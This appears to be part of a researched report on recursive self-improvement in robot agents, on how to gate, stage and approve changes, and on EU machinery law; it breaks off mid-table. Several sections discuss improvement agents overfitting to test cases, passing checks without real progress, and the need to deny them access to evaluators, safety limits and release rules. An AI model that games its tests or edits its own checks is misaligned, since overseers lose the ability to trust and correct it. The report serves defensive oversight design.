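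A robot's performance can get worse when it practises in an inaccurate simulation. The PlayWorld system trained a policy in a learned simulation of the world. With prolonged training, the policy's reward in simulation kept rising while its success on the real robot fell, because it had adapted to small errors in the simulation.

RECAP avoids part of the first problem by training on failures as well as successes, but Physical Intelligence reported only two rounds of it on most tasks, which is too few to show where the gains level off.

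### RoboRSI: releasing repairs one after another

ASPIRE's skill library improved first attempts at unfamiliar simulated tasks, so some repairs do carry over. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRSI*, describe a system that releases each repair once it passes its tests, so that later attempts can use it straight away. Four language-model agents share the work:

1. The Manager divides a job into small tasks, each with a result that the cameras can check. The Planner chooses skills for a task, and the Engineer runs them.
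2. If the attempt fails, the Reviewer looks for the earliest step that didn't produce its expected result.
3. The Reviewer proposes a change to the skill responsible for that step and leaves the others alone.
4. The system tests the change and replays recent runs of every task that uses the skill. The Manager releases it only if nothing has got worse.

Wen and colleagues compared RoboRSI with agents that used the same language model and basic tools but couldn't revise their skills between attempts. OpenETA was the best of these agents on every set of simulated tasks.

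| Simulated tasks | OpenETA | RoboRSI |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 50.7% | 56.0% |
| LIBERO-PRO | 38.5% | 49.5% |
| RoboTwin | 21.3% | 24.0% |
| LIBERO-Plus, with RoboRSI's skills frozen | 36.4% | 42.1% |

In the first three rows, RoboRSI learned from the test tasks as it went along. The last row is better evidence that the skills carry over, but LIBERO-Plus consists of familiar tasks with changes to details such as lighting or wording. RoboRSI also checks each step before moving on, which may explain much of its lead. About two-thirds of OpenETA's failures on LIBERO-Plus came from declaring the task complete too early, compared with 14% of RoboRSI's.

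A cleaner test compared RoboRSI with and without its compound skills, which are stored sequences of steps that had worked reliably. The skills raised success from 21.5% to 29.0% over 600 matched pairs of attempts and cut the typical number of tokens by 29%, so they were worth keeping. The test did not measure how much they would help with a different kind of job.

Wen and colleagues also let the system work alone for a day. After five rounds, the number of LIBERO tasks it had solved at least once had risen from 32 to 71 out of 120. The rise alone is weak evidence of improvement, because this count can't fall and would rise even without learning. If every task had the same 27% chance of success in each round, an unchanged system would have solved about 95 by the fifth. This comparison is rough because real tasks differ in difficulty.

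Over 104 runs on a real mobile robot, the system developed household cleaning skills while people set goals and supplied corrections. Progress was uneven. In one late run the robot placed only one object, although it had finished the job in earlier runs. In a demonstration with two arrangements of the room, it put away all nine objects without any change to its skills between the two.

### ReSkill: choosing what to improve

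*ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more selective about what it changes. A coding agent divides a task into stages, records which stage fails, and decides whether to change the order of the stages or the skill that one of them uses. In one task the robot could find, grasp and place a tape measure, but left it tilted in its slot. The agent kept the three working skills and added one for seating tilted objects. A new version replaces the old one only after tests of the whole task, including a comparison of both versions on the same layouts.

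Across ten simulated tasks, average success rose from 30.0% with the agent's first programs to 86.2% with its final ones, measured on the layouts used for development. In further tests, some of which had also been used to choose the programs, the final versions succeeded 83.6% of the time. For eight real tasks, Sun and colleagues used one human demonstration of each to rebuild the scene in a simulator, where the agent developed its program. The programs then succeeded in 72 of 80 attempts in simulation and 62 of 80 on the real robot.

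The median revision changed three functions, or about 0.5% of a program. On later tasks, 39% of the task-specific functions were direct copies of earlier ones. Copying suggests that the agent saved work, but a direct measure would compare how long it takes to learn the new task with and without the earlier functions. Luo and colleagues report such a measurement for ACCRUE, which carries small trained networks from one task to the next. It cut training time on later real-robot tasks by 31% to 68.5%.

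### Gains that depend on the task or the model

Skills learned on some tasks don't always help on others. In *JustRUA* (2026), a coding agent built a library of skills for GPT-6 to use in controlling a robot. After five rounds, the library slightly raised scores on the practice tasks but not on the evaluation set.

Yang and Xu (2026) had more success in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* by changing only the written guidance that a language model reads. The model controlled a simulated arm and could make at most 14 requests per task, each of which could include several movements. With its starting guidance, it succeeded in 42 of 99 attempts at kinds of task it had never practised. Guidance from five improvement runs raised this to between 60 and 84.

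The model had mainly learned to put more movements into each request. The lessons carried over to new tasks, but when Yang and Xu gave one set of guidance to a different language model, that model's successes fell from 21 to 13. It miscalculated the grasp heights and didn't adopt the habit of combining movements.

### What would count as recursive self-improvement

A robot improves recursively if what it learns from earlier improvements makes its later improvements better. Suppose the packing arm's coding agent reviews 20 repairs and finds that most "bad grasps" were really camera errors. It starts checking the camera first, and its next repairs work better. The improvement becomes recursive if the agent then uses what it has learned to redesign how it diagnoses faults, and gets even better at making repairs.

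Zhou and colleagues grade robots on a scale from L0 to L5:

| Level | What the robot changes | Where the gain appears |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing lasting without people's help | – |
| L1 | How it does the task | The same task |
| L2 | Also how it improves | The same task |
| L3 | How it does tasks | Other tasks |
| L4 | Also how it improves | Other tasks |
| L5 | As L4 | Other tasks, with independent evidence that each revised way of improving works better than the one before |

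They define a task by the sequence of skills it needs. For the packing arm, picking a part from another corner of the bin is the same task, but having to open a closed bin first makes it a different one. To reach L5, the new method of improving must produce a robot that scores higher than the one the old method produces, when both methods start from the same robot and experience and have the same budget. Neither method can be able to read or change the tests.

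Luo and colleagues instead rank the claims that an experiment can support:

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| The robot behaves better | The robot before and after, on the same test |
| A gain helps later learning | Two identical learners, one with the stored data or skill and one without |
| The learning procedure is better | Two identical learners, one trained by the old procedure and one by the new |
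| Recursion, first link | Procedures designed for new failures with and without the lessons of earlier repairs |
| Recursion, second link | An improver that revised itself using those lessons, against both its previous version and a revision made without them |

The improver here is whatever revises the learning procedure, such as a coding agent. The matching matters because later rounds usually have other advantages. If the packing arm gains 5 percentage points in one round and 10 in the next, the second round may have had more attempts or easier parts. Zhou's test for L5 shows whether a revised procedure works better, and Luo's test for recursion also shows whether the system's own lessons caused the improvement.

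Both reviews conclude that no robot system they examined has demonstrated recursive self-improvement. Luo and colleagues list 15 systems that use the term, including RoboRSI, which they credit with better behaviour. PhysEvo comes closest to recursive self-improvement in design, because one agent revises both the robot's tools and the tools the agent itself uses to diagnose failures. It scored 62.0% on simulated tasks, against 47.2% for the best published alternative, but nobody has run it with the diagnostic tools frozen to see whether revising them helped.

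Software researchers have run such controls, with mixed results. In HyperAgents, an agent that could revise itself reached a median score of 0.372 at designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot, compared with 0.213 when the agent making the improvements stayed fixed. In AIDE², an evolved agent that took over the improvement process did about as well as the human-designed version, scoring 0.780 against 0.782.

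### A two-round test

Luo and colleagues propose an experiment that tests each link of recursion separately:

1. The improver makes a first round of repairs and records what it learned. The researchers keep a copy of its knowledge from before the round.
2. Using the old knowledge and the new, it designs two learning procedures for failures it hasn't seen. Identical learners train with each. If the new knowledge leads to better learners, the first link holds.
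3. In the second round, it receives another set of repair records and revises itself twice, once with the knowledge from the first round and once without it.
4. Both revisions and the unrevised improver design procedures for unseen failures. The second link holds if the revision made with the knowledge beats the other two.

Every version gets the same number of trials and the same amount of computing time and human help, and none can change how the researchers judge success. The researchers can use simulations and old recordings to reject poor versions before any real trials.

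Even so, the test would take a lot of robot time. Suppose the packing arm compares four versions: the improver with its old knowledge, the same improver with its new knowledge, and the two revisions. Each designs a procedure for five kinds of failure, and three learners train with each procedure, which makes 60 training runs. Each run has 600 practice attempts and 200 test attempts. At 30 seconds per attempt, the arm would need 400 hours, or about 55 nights of idle time. This doesn't count resets, wear or the repairs that produce the knowledge.

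Yang and Xu ran a smaller comparison in simulation and graded it on Zhou's scale. Their system could rewrite its method for turning failures into guidance. At first it filled the method with instructions for operating its particular arm, and none of its revisions helped. The researchers then required a method that would work for any robot, and the system adopted one of its next three revisions.

In fresh tests, the new method produced better guidance in all three runs, while the old one did so in one of three. Robots using the resulting guidance succeeded in 229 of 297 attempts, compared with 166 for the old method. But with only three runs per method, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. The new method also failed a safety condition set in advance, because the arm touched the table in two attempts. Part of the gripper hung 12 mm below the point whose position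 the software reported, so the model didn't have accurate information about how close the gripper was to the table. Yang and Xu conclude that they have shown L3 but not L5, and that the evidence for L4 is unresolved.

### 123 rounds without solving the main task

The agents in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* kept making changes that passed their tests, but the robot never managed to put the condiments on the top shelf of the simulated fridge or an item in a cabinet. It sometimes got an item into a sink, mostly because it dropped the item and it happened to fall in.

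Some of the changes were impressive. The condiments started out of view, and once the evaluator reported this correctly, the agents found a model for choosing where to look, fixed a bug in it and gave the robot a working search skill. But most of their accepted changes concerned perception, the first step of every task, because the robot seldom got further. Improvements to later steps had little effect:

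gain in task success = chance of reaching the step × improvement in the step × chance of finishing afterwards

If a robot gets as far as the grasp in 10% of attempts and finishes the task after 20% of good grasps, making the grasp 30 percentage points more reliable adds only 0.6 points to overall success, or about one extra success in 167 attempts. In round 118 the agents improved the grasp, and the improvement held up in new scenes, but the robot completed no task in the next five rounds.

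The top shelf posed a different problem because the robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't tell which was the top one. The agents tried to make up for this by adding geometric rules, and the skill grew to about 3,000 lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds. A vision-language model identified the correct shelf in all four recorded views that the researcher tried. The agents began looking for such models only after a person suggested it, and the robot's programs never called the first ones the agents installed.

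People also made 113 repairs to the tests, memory and instructions around the agents, about twice as many as the agents' accepted changes. In one case, the agents stopped requesting new models after the memory recorded earlier requests as failed attempts, although nobody had followed them up. So people did most of the work of improving the process itself. This was one long run without a control, and ASPIRE has done well on shorter tasks, but the run shows how a system can keep passing tests without getting closer to its goal.

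### Robots may improve quickly without recursion

A robot can also improve by getting a better language model. ASPIRE gained 43 percentage points when it moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, and few of the robots in this section gained as much from their own experience. If language models keep improving at this rate, a factory might gain more from replacing the model every few months than from using a robot that learns how to learn.

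However, a newer model doesn't always help. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 48.6% of attempts on a set of LIBERO-PRO tasks, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol managed 38.3%. On RoboTwin, Sol did better, with 24 successes out of 150 to GPT-5.5's 19. In the 123-round study, GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol after round 75, but the fridge task remained unsolved. Better reasoning may also help less with movement itself. In a test described by Hu and colleagues, Astra controlled a simulated robot. It did best on tasks that depended on understanding the instruction and scene, and worst on those that needed precise or fast motion. A new model might therefore help the packing arm more with planning a slide than with carrying one out when a part starts to jam.

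A change of model can also make the robot's old lessons less useful, as it did with Yang and Xu's guidance. Before switching, the factory could run the new model on the same boxes with and without the old model's notes. If the new model packs better without the notes, the factory should discard them.

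## How should a changed procedure be tested and approved?

Suppose the packing arm's coding agent has written a program that slides each part down the wall of the box. During practice runs at night, it packs a box in 26 seconds, compared with 30 for the current program. Before the arm uses it on customers' boxes, the factory needs to know whether sliding fails or damages parts more often. It also needs a way to return to the current program if the tests miss a problem.

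The change could go through these stages:

| Stage | What happens to the sliding program | What would hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent states what it changed, why, and what should improve | No target, or no earlier version to return to |
| Simulation | The program packs thousands of simulated boxes | Collisions, or jams that the old program avoids |
| Limited trials | The real arm packs test boxes, slowly at first | A damaged part, or a force near the limit |
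| Regression tests | The arm repeats its other jobs | Any job that has got worse |
| Approval | The responsible engineer reads the results and decides | Missing evidence, or an effect on another station |
| Staged release | The arm slides parts into one box in ten | More failures than in the other nine |
| Monitoring | The factory inspects parts and watches failures and forces | Cracks or extra failures, which bring the old program back |

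The agent should name its target before the tests, because otherwise it can pick whichever figure happened to improve. Luo and colleagues also propose that it record the model and instructions behind the change, the code changes, and the safeguards that relied on the old behaviour. The safeguards are important for the slide because the arm's collision check may treat any contact with the wall of the box as a fault, and someone would then have to relax the check before the slide could work.

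Testing a program in simulation takes little effort and can justify rejecting it, but is a poor basis for approving it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a review of how to justify trust in robots, compares six stages of evaluation by what they cover. Simulation covers physical contact only partly. Of the six, only a limited pilot in the workplace fully covers real use.

The review also recommends counting only safe successes instead of all successes. If the arm fills a box but cracks a part, that is an unsafe success, and if it gives up on a box without damaging anything, that is a safe failure. If sliding turns safe failures into unsafe successes, the ordinary success rate rises even though the results are worse.

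### How many trials are enough?

ENPIRE's agents aimed for 50 successes in a row on the pin task. This sounds convincing, but a fairly unreliable robot can do it. If a robot fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

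p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures a day at 2,000 boxes | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 116 | 25 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 | 2.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 25 hours |

A robot arm that fails on 2% of boxes has a 36% chance of packing 50 in a row without a failure. If it can keep trying until it does, it will eventually succeed, so the factory should fix the number of trials in advance.

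The current program fails on about 2% of boxes, so no similar version will get through 3,000 without a failure. The 3,000-box test is better suited to rarer and more serious events, such as a force above the limit. If one such event occurs, the arm needs about 4,750 trials in total to support the same claim that the event happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

Trials also provide less evidence when they are similar. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) makes this point about automatic checkers. A checker must handle about 59 different tasks without a mistake to show that it passes at most 5% of bad attempts. In one test, a checker's four mistakes all came from repeated runs of a single task. Counting tasks instead of runs raised the upper limit on its error rate from 20% to 37%. Similarly, filling 3,000 boxes from one batch of parts provides little evidence that a procedure will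 work on the next batch if its parts are slightly wider.

The slide's speed is much easier to test than its reliability. A saving of 4 seconds should be obvious within a few dozen boxes, while a rise in failures from 2% to 3% could take thousands to establish. Running the old and new programs from the same starting positions helps, because luck that affects both equally cancels out. The comparison then depends only on the starts where one program succeeds and the other fails, which might be ten out of 1,000.

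### Why a test weakens when it chooses the winner

Suppose the agent writes 20 programs that all succeed 90% of the time, and the factory tests each on 50 boxes. The best score will be 96% or higher about nine times in ten. A program's score therefore tends to overstate its success rate when the program is chosen because of that score rather than in advance.

*Scale and Selection* (2026) shows that a robot agent can improve on its test cases with little or no improvement on other tasks. Another agent kept revising the robot agent's harness, and a new version replaced the old one only if it did strictly better on the same test cases. With five cases per round, success on those cases rose from 20% to 40% over 30 rounds. But on 100 attempts at other tasks, the final version scored 47%, compared with 51% for the original. With ten cases, the score on the tests rose from 30% to 70%, but the score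 on other tasks reached only 54%.

Training a robot policy on the cases used to test it can inflate its score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined a published policy whose training had included the starting positions used in its test. In *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*, they estimate that this added 16.8 percentage points, about a fifth of the policy's reported score.

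Repeatedly checking a test's results while it runs causes a similar problem, because the agent can stop at a lucky moment. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) found that this raised the rate of false promotions to 16.1%, about three times the intended rate. Yu's system promotes a new policy outright only if the gain is at least 1.5 times the margin of error, and it gives policies with smaller gains a second, paired test. This cut false promotions from 5–21 per 1,000 runs to 1 per 1,000.

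The factory can draw new starting positions for each round and keep a final set of tests that it uses only once. The independent evaluator holds the final set and keeps it hidden from the improvement procedure. Zhou and colleagues point out that secrecy alone isn't enough. If the evaluator's verdicts affect which changes the agent proposes next, the agent is learning from the tests without seeing them, and the factory needs new ones.

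### RegenHarness and its release rule

Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *RegenHarness*, set out a complete rule for releasing changes to a robot's harness. The harness decides which of the robot's abilities to use, checks whether each step worked, and chooses what to do after a failure. Records of past jobs suggest changes to these decisions. Each proposal names the part it affects, the records that prompted it, the intended effect and the version to go back to. The system releases the change only if all four of these conditions hold:

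1. The new version keeps every safety condition and every requirement for evidence that a step has worked.
2. It does no worse on a fixed set of regression tests.
3. It improves a measure named in advance.
4. Someone, or something, with the authority to release it does so.

The regression tests include ordinary jobs and awkward situations, such as out-of-date sensor readings, a command that arrives twice, or a job interrupted halfway. A new version takes effect only between jobs, so the packing arm would never change programs with a part in its gripper. If a release fails, the system returns to the last accepted version. The software that proposes changes can't weaken the release rule or the safety systems underneath it.

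The second condition matters because a gain on one set of tasks can hide a loss on another. In *DynaHarness* (2026), the version of a robot agent that did best on altered LIBERO tasks succeeded in 46.7% of 2,000 attempts at the standard ones, while versions adapted to the standard tasks scored 97% to 98%. Nearly all the failures were timeouts, which suggests that a setting suited the altered tasks but not the standard ones. The loss was also very uneven, with 86.2% success on one group of tasks and 0.4% on another. The factory should therefore check the results for each of the packing arm's jobs as well as the average.

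RegenHarness ran on a real four-legged robot in an office. In the main test, someone asked the robot to check a storage area. It walked there along a 17.6-metre route, took eight photographs, sent a report that boxes were blocking a passage, walked back and announced the result. In another test, it walked a circuit that ended where it began. The robot started close enough to the finish to count as having arrived, so the software also required evidence that it had left and come back.

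These tests show that the harness can tie a claim of success to evidence. They didn't involve handling objects or test the release rule. Wang and colleagues describe how to compare an accepted change with the version before it, but they report no such comparison and no count of changes accepted, refused or reversed. The rule is a sensible specification, but evidence about how well such rules work has to come from other systems.

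### What a gate catches and what it costs

A gate is a test that a new version must pass before it replaces the old one. Its value depends on how often updates are bad. In simulations in *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*, a deliberately poor training method tended to make a policy worse. With that method, keeping an update only if it matched or beat the previous version in 200 new scenes gave a success rate 8.4 to 15.5 percentage points higher after six rounds than keeping every update. With a training method that worked, a looser gate that accepted drops of up to five percentage points did about as well as the strict one.

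A gate can also be so strict that it rejects every update. *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) tested two gates on the same stream of updates in a simplified pushing task. One had such a cautious standard of proof that it accepted none. The other, a paired test, accepted 31.6% of them, using 2,000 attempts at each stage, which would take the packing arm a full working day. In separate runs, a robot learned better when it accepted every update and rehearsed its old tasks than when it used either gate. This is weak evidence for letting a real arm do the same, because the problem was constructed and a bad update could harm only performance.

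Even an accurate gate may not pick the best version. In the one series of trained policies that Yu measured, every method of choosing by test results did 5.6 to 10 percentage points worse than taking the last policy. Yu therefore defends the gate as a way to let the system run unattended, and doesn't claim that it chooses better than a person.

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, first released in April 2026) is the most direct test of a gate together with rollback. They trained a simulated two-armed robot to put a peg in a hole, and at three points in each of four runs they replaced the new version with a damaged one. The gate compared the old and new versions on 30 fresh attempts each and accepted the new one if its average score was within 10% of the old one's. Rollback instead released every new version, then restored the previous one if the score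 fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

| Method | Damaged versions caught | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 12 of 12 | Refused 22.5% of the undamaged versions |
| Rollback | 9 of 12 | Every damaged version went into use first |
| Neither | 0 of 12 | Score fell by an average of 14.5% after each |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers made the damage so large that the gate could hardly miss it. The refusals are more informative. They ranged from none in two runs to 40% and 50% in the others, though nobody checked whether the refused versions were really better. Rollback missed all three damaged versions in one run and none in the rest. In further tests with milder damage, it never triggered, because the losses were smaller than the 15% it allows.

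On the packing arm, that allowance would be far too large. The success rate could fall from 98% to 84%, raising the number of failed boxes from 40 a day to 320, without triggering a rollback. A slow decline would also go undetected. If every new version were 5% worse than the one before, each would pass both the gate and the rollback check, yet the tenth would be 40% worse than the original. The factory should keep the original program's results and compare every new version with them.

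### Releasing the slide in stages

Software companies often give a new version to a small share of users first. The packing arm can test a new procedure in a similar way, by sliding parts into one box in ten and lowering them into the rest. Both programs then run with the same parts, worn gripper and lighting, so the comparison is fair even if conditions change during the week.

This also limits hidden damage. If sliding cracks parts as often as dropping them did, about 25 cracked parts will leave the factory before the first returns, instead of 250. The factory can find out much sooner by inspecting every part in the first 500 boxes packed by sliding, which takes two and a half days. At that crack rate, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one crack among the 3,000 parts. Even if it finds none, sliding could still crack almost 12 parts a day once every box is packed that way, so some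 inspection should continue.

Ordinary failures are easier to monitor. If an average of 40 boxes fail each day, the daily count will usually vary by chance between about 28 and 52. A count of 60 deserves an immediate look, but 45 is within the expected range. Rising contact forces, repeated grasps and near misses may give an earlier warning than failures do.

If the factory goes back to the old program, it has to restore everything that program relied on. Luo and colleagues recommend storing compatible sets of software, because an old grasp may not work with a new camera model. Qin and colleagues add that the surroundings may have changed since the old version last worked. If the factory keeps using the old program to lower parts into nine boxes in ten, it can check every day that the program still works.

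### Small risks add up

A robot that improves itself makes many changes, and each brings some risk. If δ₁ is an upper limit on the chance of harm from the first update, δ₂ from the second, and so on, then

chance of any harm ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ

If each of 200 updates has at most a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful update is at most 20%, even if the risks are related. If the risks are independent and each is exactly 0.1%, that chance is 18.1%. Zhou and colleagues stress that the limit for each update has to be valid for the system at the time of that update, and that rejected trials and resets also carry risk.

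To keep the total below 1%, each of the 200 updates could have at most a 0.005% chance of causing harm, or 1 in 20,000. A factory could not establish that by testing each update, so for rare and serious harms it has to rely mostly on guards that work whatever program the arm is running.

### Guards that stay in place while the method changes

| Guard | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
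| Speed limit | The arm moves no faster than a set speed | The speed reading is right |
| Force limit | The arm stops pushing when the measured force reaches a threshold | The sensor registers the contact, and the arm reacts before the force climbs much further |
| Separate safety controller | A simpler, tested controller takes over from a risky one | It takes over while it can still recover, and it suits the current gripper and load |
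| Control barrier function | The arm stays inside a defined safe region | The model of the arm's motion is accurate, sensor errors are small, and the motors can brake hard enough |
| Emergency stop | The arm stops when someone presses a button or a safety circuit trips | Someone, or something, notices in time, and stopping is safe |

A control barrier function works by measuring how much safety margin is left. Call the margin h, so that h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A filter then changes the arm's commands as little as possible to satisfy

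rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

If h is the distance to the fence and k is 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 50 cm away, at 0.2 metres per second from 10 cm, and not at all at the fence. An arm that obeyed this rule perfectly would never cross the fence, but a position reading that is a tenth of a second old could be wrong by 2 cm at 0.2 metres per second, so engineers have to add a margin for delay.

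Changing a procedure can make a guard unreliable even if the guard itself stays the same. Suppose the packing arm starts carrying two parts at a time. The extra weight makes the arm harder to stop, so a barrier function based on one part may let it approach the fence too fast. Engineers therefore have to recheck the assumptions behind the guard after any change to the load, the gripper, the sensors or the timing of commands.

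The emergency stop depends on people more than the other guards do. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels a metre in the second it takes someone to react, so it needs automatic limits to guard against fast collisions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also warns that stopping can itself be dangerous, for example if a robot is carrying a person or keeping its balance. A packing arm can usually stop safely where it is, but one with a suction cup may drop its part if the stop cuts the vacuum.

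A guard that blocks a robot's unsafe commands needs testing as carefully as the program it guards. Qin and colleagues built one that reduced safety violations by 98% to 100% on five of their six simulated tasks, mainly by stopping the robot from moving. They had placed a forbidden zone across the middle of the workspace, and the guard cancelled between 75% and 100% of all commands. The robot completed no tasks with the guard on, although without it the robot had succeeded at only one, in 2% of attempts. That task used two arms, and the guard removed only 34.9% of violations there because it monitored only one arm.

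In one case, the first assessment of a guard counted violations but not completed tasks, so a guard that paralysed the robot looked almost perfect. Running a program known to be safe, to see whether the guard let it finish, would have exposed the problem. Once a guard is in use, the factory should also record how often it intervenes. If a program for sliding boxes reaches its force limit on every tenth box, the limit works but the program isn't ready.

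### Who may change what

A test, force limit or rollback rule can't protect the factory from the agent's mistakes if the agent can edit it. Luo and colleagues would give the improvement procedure only the access it needs for the current experiment, and a separate service would control releases, limits and stops.

| What might change | What the improvement procedure may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
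| Grasps, paths and order of steps | Edit them and run approved trials | The release service, under rules that people set |
| The success detector used in practice | Propose a new version | An engineer, after independent tests |
| The independent evaluator | Nothing | The people responsible for testing |
| Speed, force and workspace limits | Request a change and explain why | A safety engineer |
| Emergency stops and brakes | Nothing | A safety engineer, with a physical test |
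| Release and rollback rules | Nothing | The people who answer for the line |

ENPIRE already applies this principle by locking its detector and reset. For the slide, the agent would report that the collision check blocks contact with the wall. The safety engineer could then allow light contact with the box and keep the old rule for everything else.

Changing the success detector needs particular care, because the old detector shouldn't be used to evaluate its replacement. A new detector that accepts more boxes might be better at recognising good work, or it might just accept more bad work. Zhou and colleagues would settle this by running the improvement procedure once with each detector and having the independent evaluator score the two resulting robots.

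Two checks that rely on the same camera aren't independent, even if they have separate software permissions. Both will miss a crack on the underside of a part. An inspector who takes parts out of the box and turns them over provides a different kind of evidence. Luo and colleagues think the same people can run the whole process, as long as proposing, approving, carrying out and judging a change don't all depend on one component that the change could affect.

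### How much should people approve?

Coding agents try ideas too quickly for anyone to approve every experiment. Zhou and colleagues distinguish permission to run trials under set conditions from the decision to keep a change. People can permit a whole night of practice at once, then review only the changes that the agent proposes to put into use.

Suppose 200 such changes a year reach that point, and an engineer needs an hour to examine one.

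| Arrangement | Engineer's time in a year | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every change | 200 hours | Harm that the tests didn't reveal, and details that a tired reviewer waves through |
| Approve only changes outside preset bounds, say 30 of them | 30 hours, plus the work of setting the bounds | Harm within the bounds, and small changes that add up |
| Release first and review every change weekly, at 10 minutes each | 33 hours | Anything irreversible that happens before the review |

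Having an engineer approve every change is the most cautious arrangement, but it adds little if the engineer sees only the test results the software used. With a weekly review, the arm could pack up to 14,000 boxes using a bad method before anyone checked it. Allowing changes within preset limits saves the most time, but the limits must be measured from the last procedure a person approved. Otherwise, ten successive changes that each speed up a movement by 5% could make it 63% faster without crossing a limit.

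The factory can combine the three. A person should approve any change that affects a guard, a test or another station, or that could cause damage that takes a long time to show. Luo and colleagues likewise suggest reserving human attention for irreversible contact, unfamiliar situations, conflicting evidence, and changes to safety-related parts. Small changes that the factory can reverse within minutes can go ahead within bounds, with a weekly review of a sample. The law may require more for some machines.

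The slide would need individual approval because it brings parts into contact with the box in a new way and requires a change to the collision check. Once the slide is in use, the agent could adjust the sliding speed by up to 10% on its own, as long as the contact force stays below the approved limit and the inspector keeps turning parts over.

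## What do law and safety standards require when a machine changes how it works?

The factory's approval of the slide may not be enough, because the arm must also comply with safety law. In the European Union, a manufacturer assesses a machine against the legal requirements before selling it, declares that it complies and attaches the CE mark. The assessment describes the machine as built, but a packing arm that rewrites its program may behave quite differently a year later while still carrying the same mark.

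Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, describe three gaps that this leaves:

- **Recertification.** Robot-safety standards assume that behaviour is fixed before the robot goes into use, and they give no clear way to reassess a robot as it changes.
- **Audit.** There is no agreed way to establish afterwards what changed and what effect it had.
- **Responsibility.** If a behaviour that the robot developed by itself injures someone, it is unclear who should answer for it.

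European law now covers part of each gap, though some of the rules do not apply yet.

### When a change calls for a new assessment

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Its test for reassessment is whether someone has made a "substantial modification". A change counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

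1. It comes after the machine's sale or first use, and may be physical or digital.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A new program can therefore be a substantial modification even if the hardware stays the same. But the fourth condition excludes many changes. If the packing arm moves in a riskier way and the existing fence still protects everyone, the change probably isn't substantial.

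Under the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), a person or company that substantially modifies a machine legally becomes its manufacturer and must assess the modified machine and declare that it complies. They don't have to repeat tests on parts of a production line that the change doesn't affect. Ordinary repairs don't count as substantial modifications as long as the machine still complies.

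Only a person or an organisation can take on this role, not the robot. If a coding agent makes a change that nobody chose, the most likely candidate is the company that deployed the agent, but the article doesn't cover this case.

### Machines that are meant to change

A change that the manufacturer planned is never a substantial modification, however large. The manufacturer must instead address it before the sale, in the first risk assessment, which must cover foreseen software updates and hazards that could arise from the intended evolution of the machine's "self-evolving behaviour".

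The regulation also requires the control systems of such machines to keep each machine within its "defined task and movement space" and to let people correct it at any time to keep it safe. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.

Sliding parts into a box would keep the packing arm within its task and its fence. Moving the parts bin might fall outside the task, even if the arm could reach the bin, because the manufacturer may have defined the task as packing only. How much a robot may redesign its job therefore depends partly on how broadly the manufacturer described it.

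The strictest procedure applies to machine learning that performs a safety function and has self-evolving behaviour, such as a camera system that keeps learning to recognise people and stops the arm when one comes close. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the EU's machinery expert group confirm that this procedure must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government to assess products. If the learning system is built into a machine, the procedure covers only that system. An agent that edits the packing program but can't change the safety functions would not require this procedure.

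The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, warns that the term covers much more than many engineers would assume. If it includes neural networks that were trained before sale and haven't changed since, many ordinary vision systems with safety functions will need assessment by a notified body.

Official guidance may settle this. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the European Commission planned to publish its guide to the regulation in the fourth quarter of 2026, and draft chapters on selected requirements date from October. In the *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions*, industry groups asked the Commission to delay the assessment rules for self-evolving safety systems until at least 24 months after the guidance on them was final.

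### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. But for systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider had already determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

This rule no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act and moves most requirements for these systems into machinery law. The Commission must write new machinery requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

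The Commission does not have to carry over Article 43 of the AI Act. This may make little difference, since machinery law already exempts changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. But the AI Act requires a written description of the changes for its exemption, while the machinery definition does not. A manufacturer would still be wise to write the plan down, because it may have to prove what it foresaw.

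The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI used only for purposes such as performance optimisation or quality control doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. If the packing arm works behind a fence, an agent that shortens its cycle probably falls outside the definition. The agent might fall inside it if the arm worked next to people and depended on the agent's program to avoid hitting them.

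These are the dates as they stand in early December 2026:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
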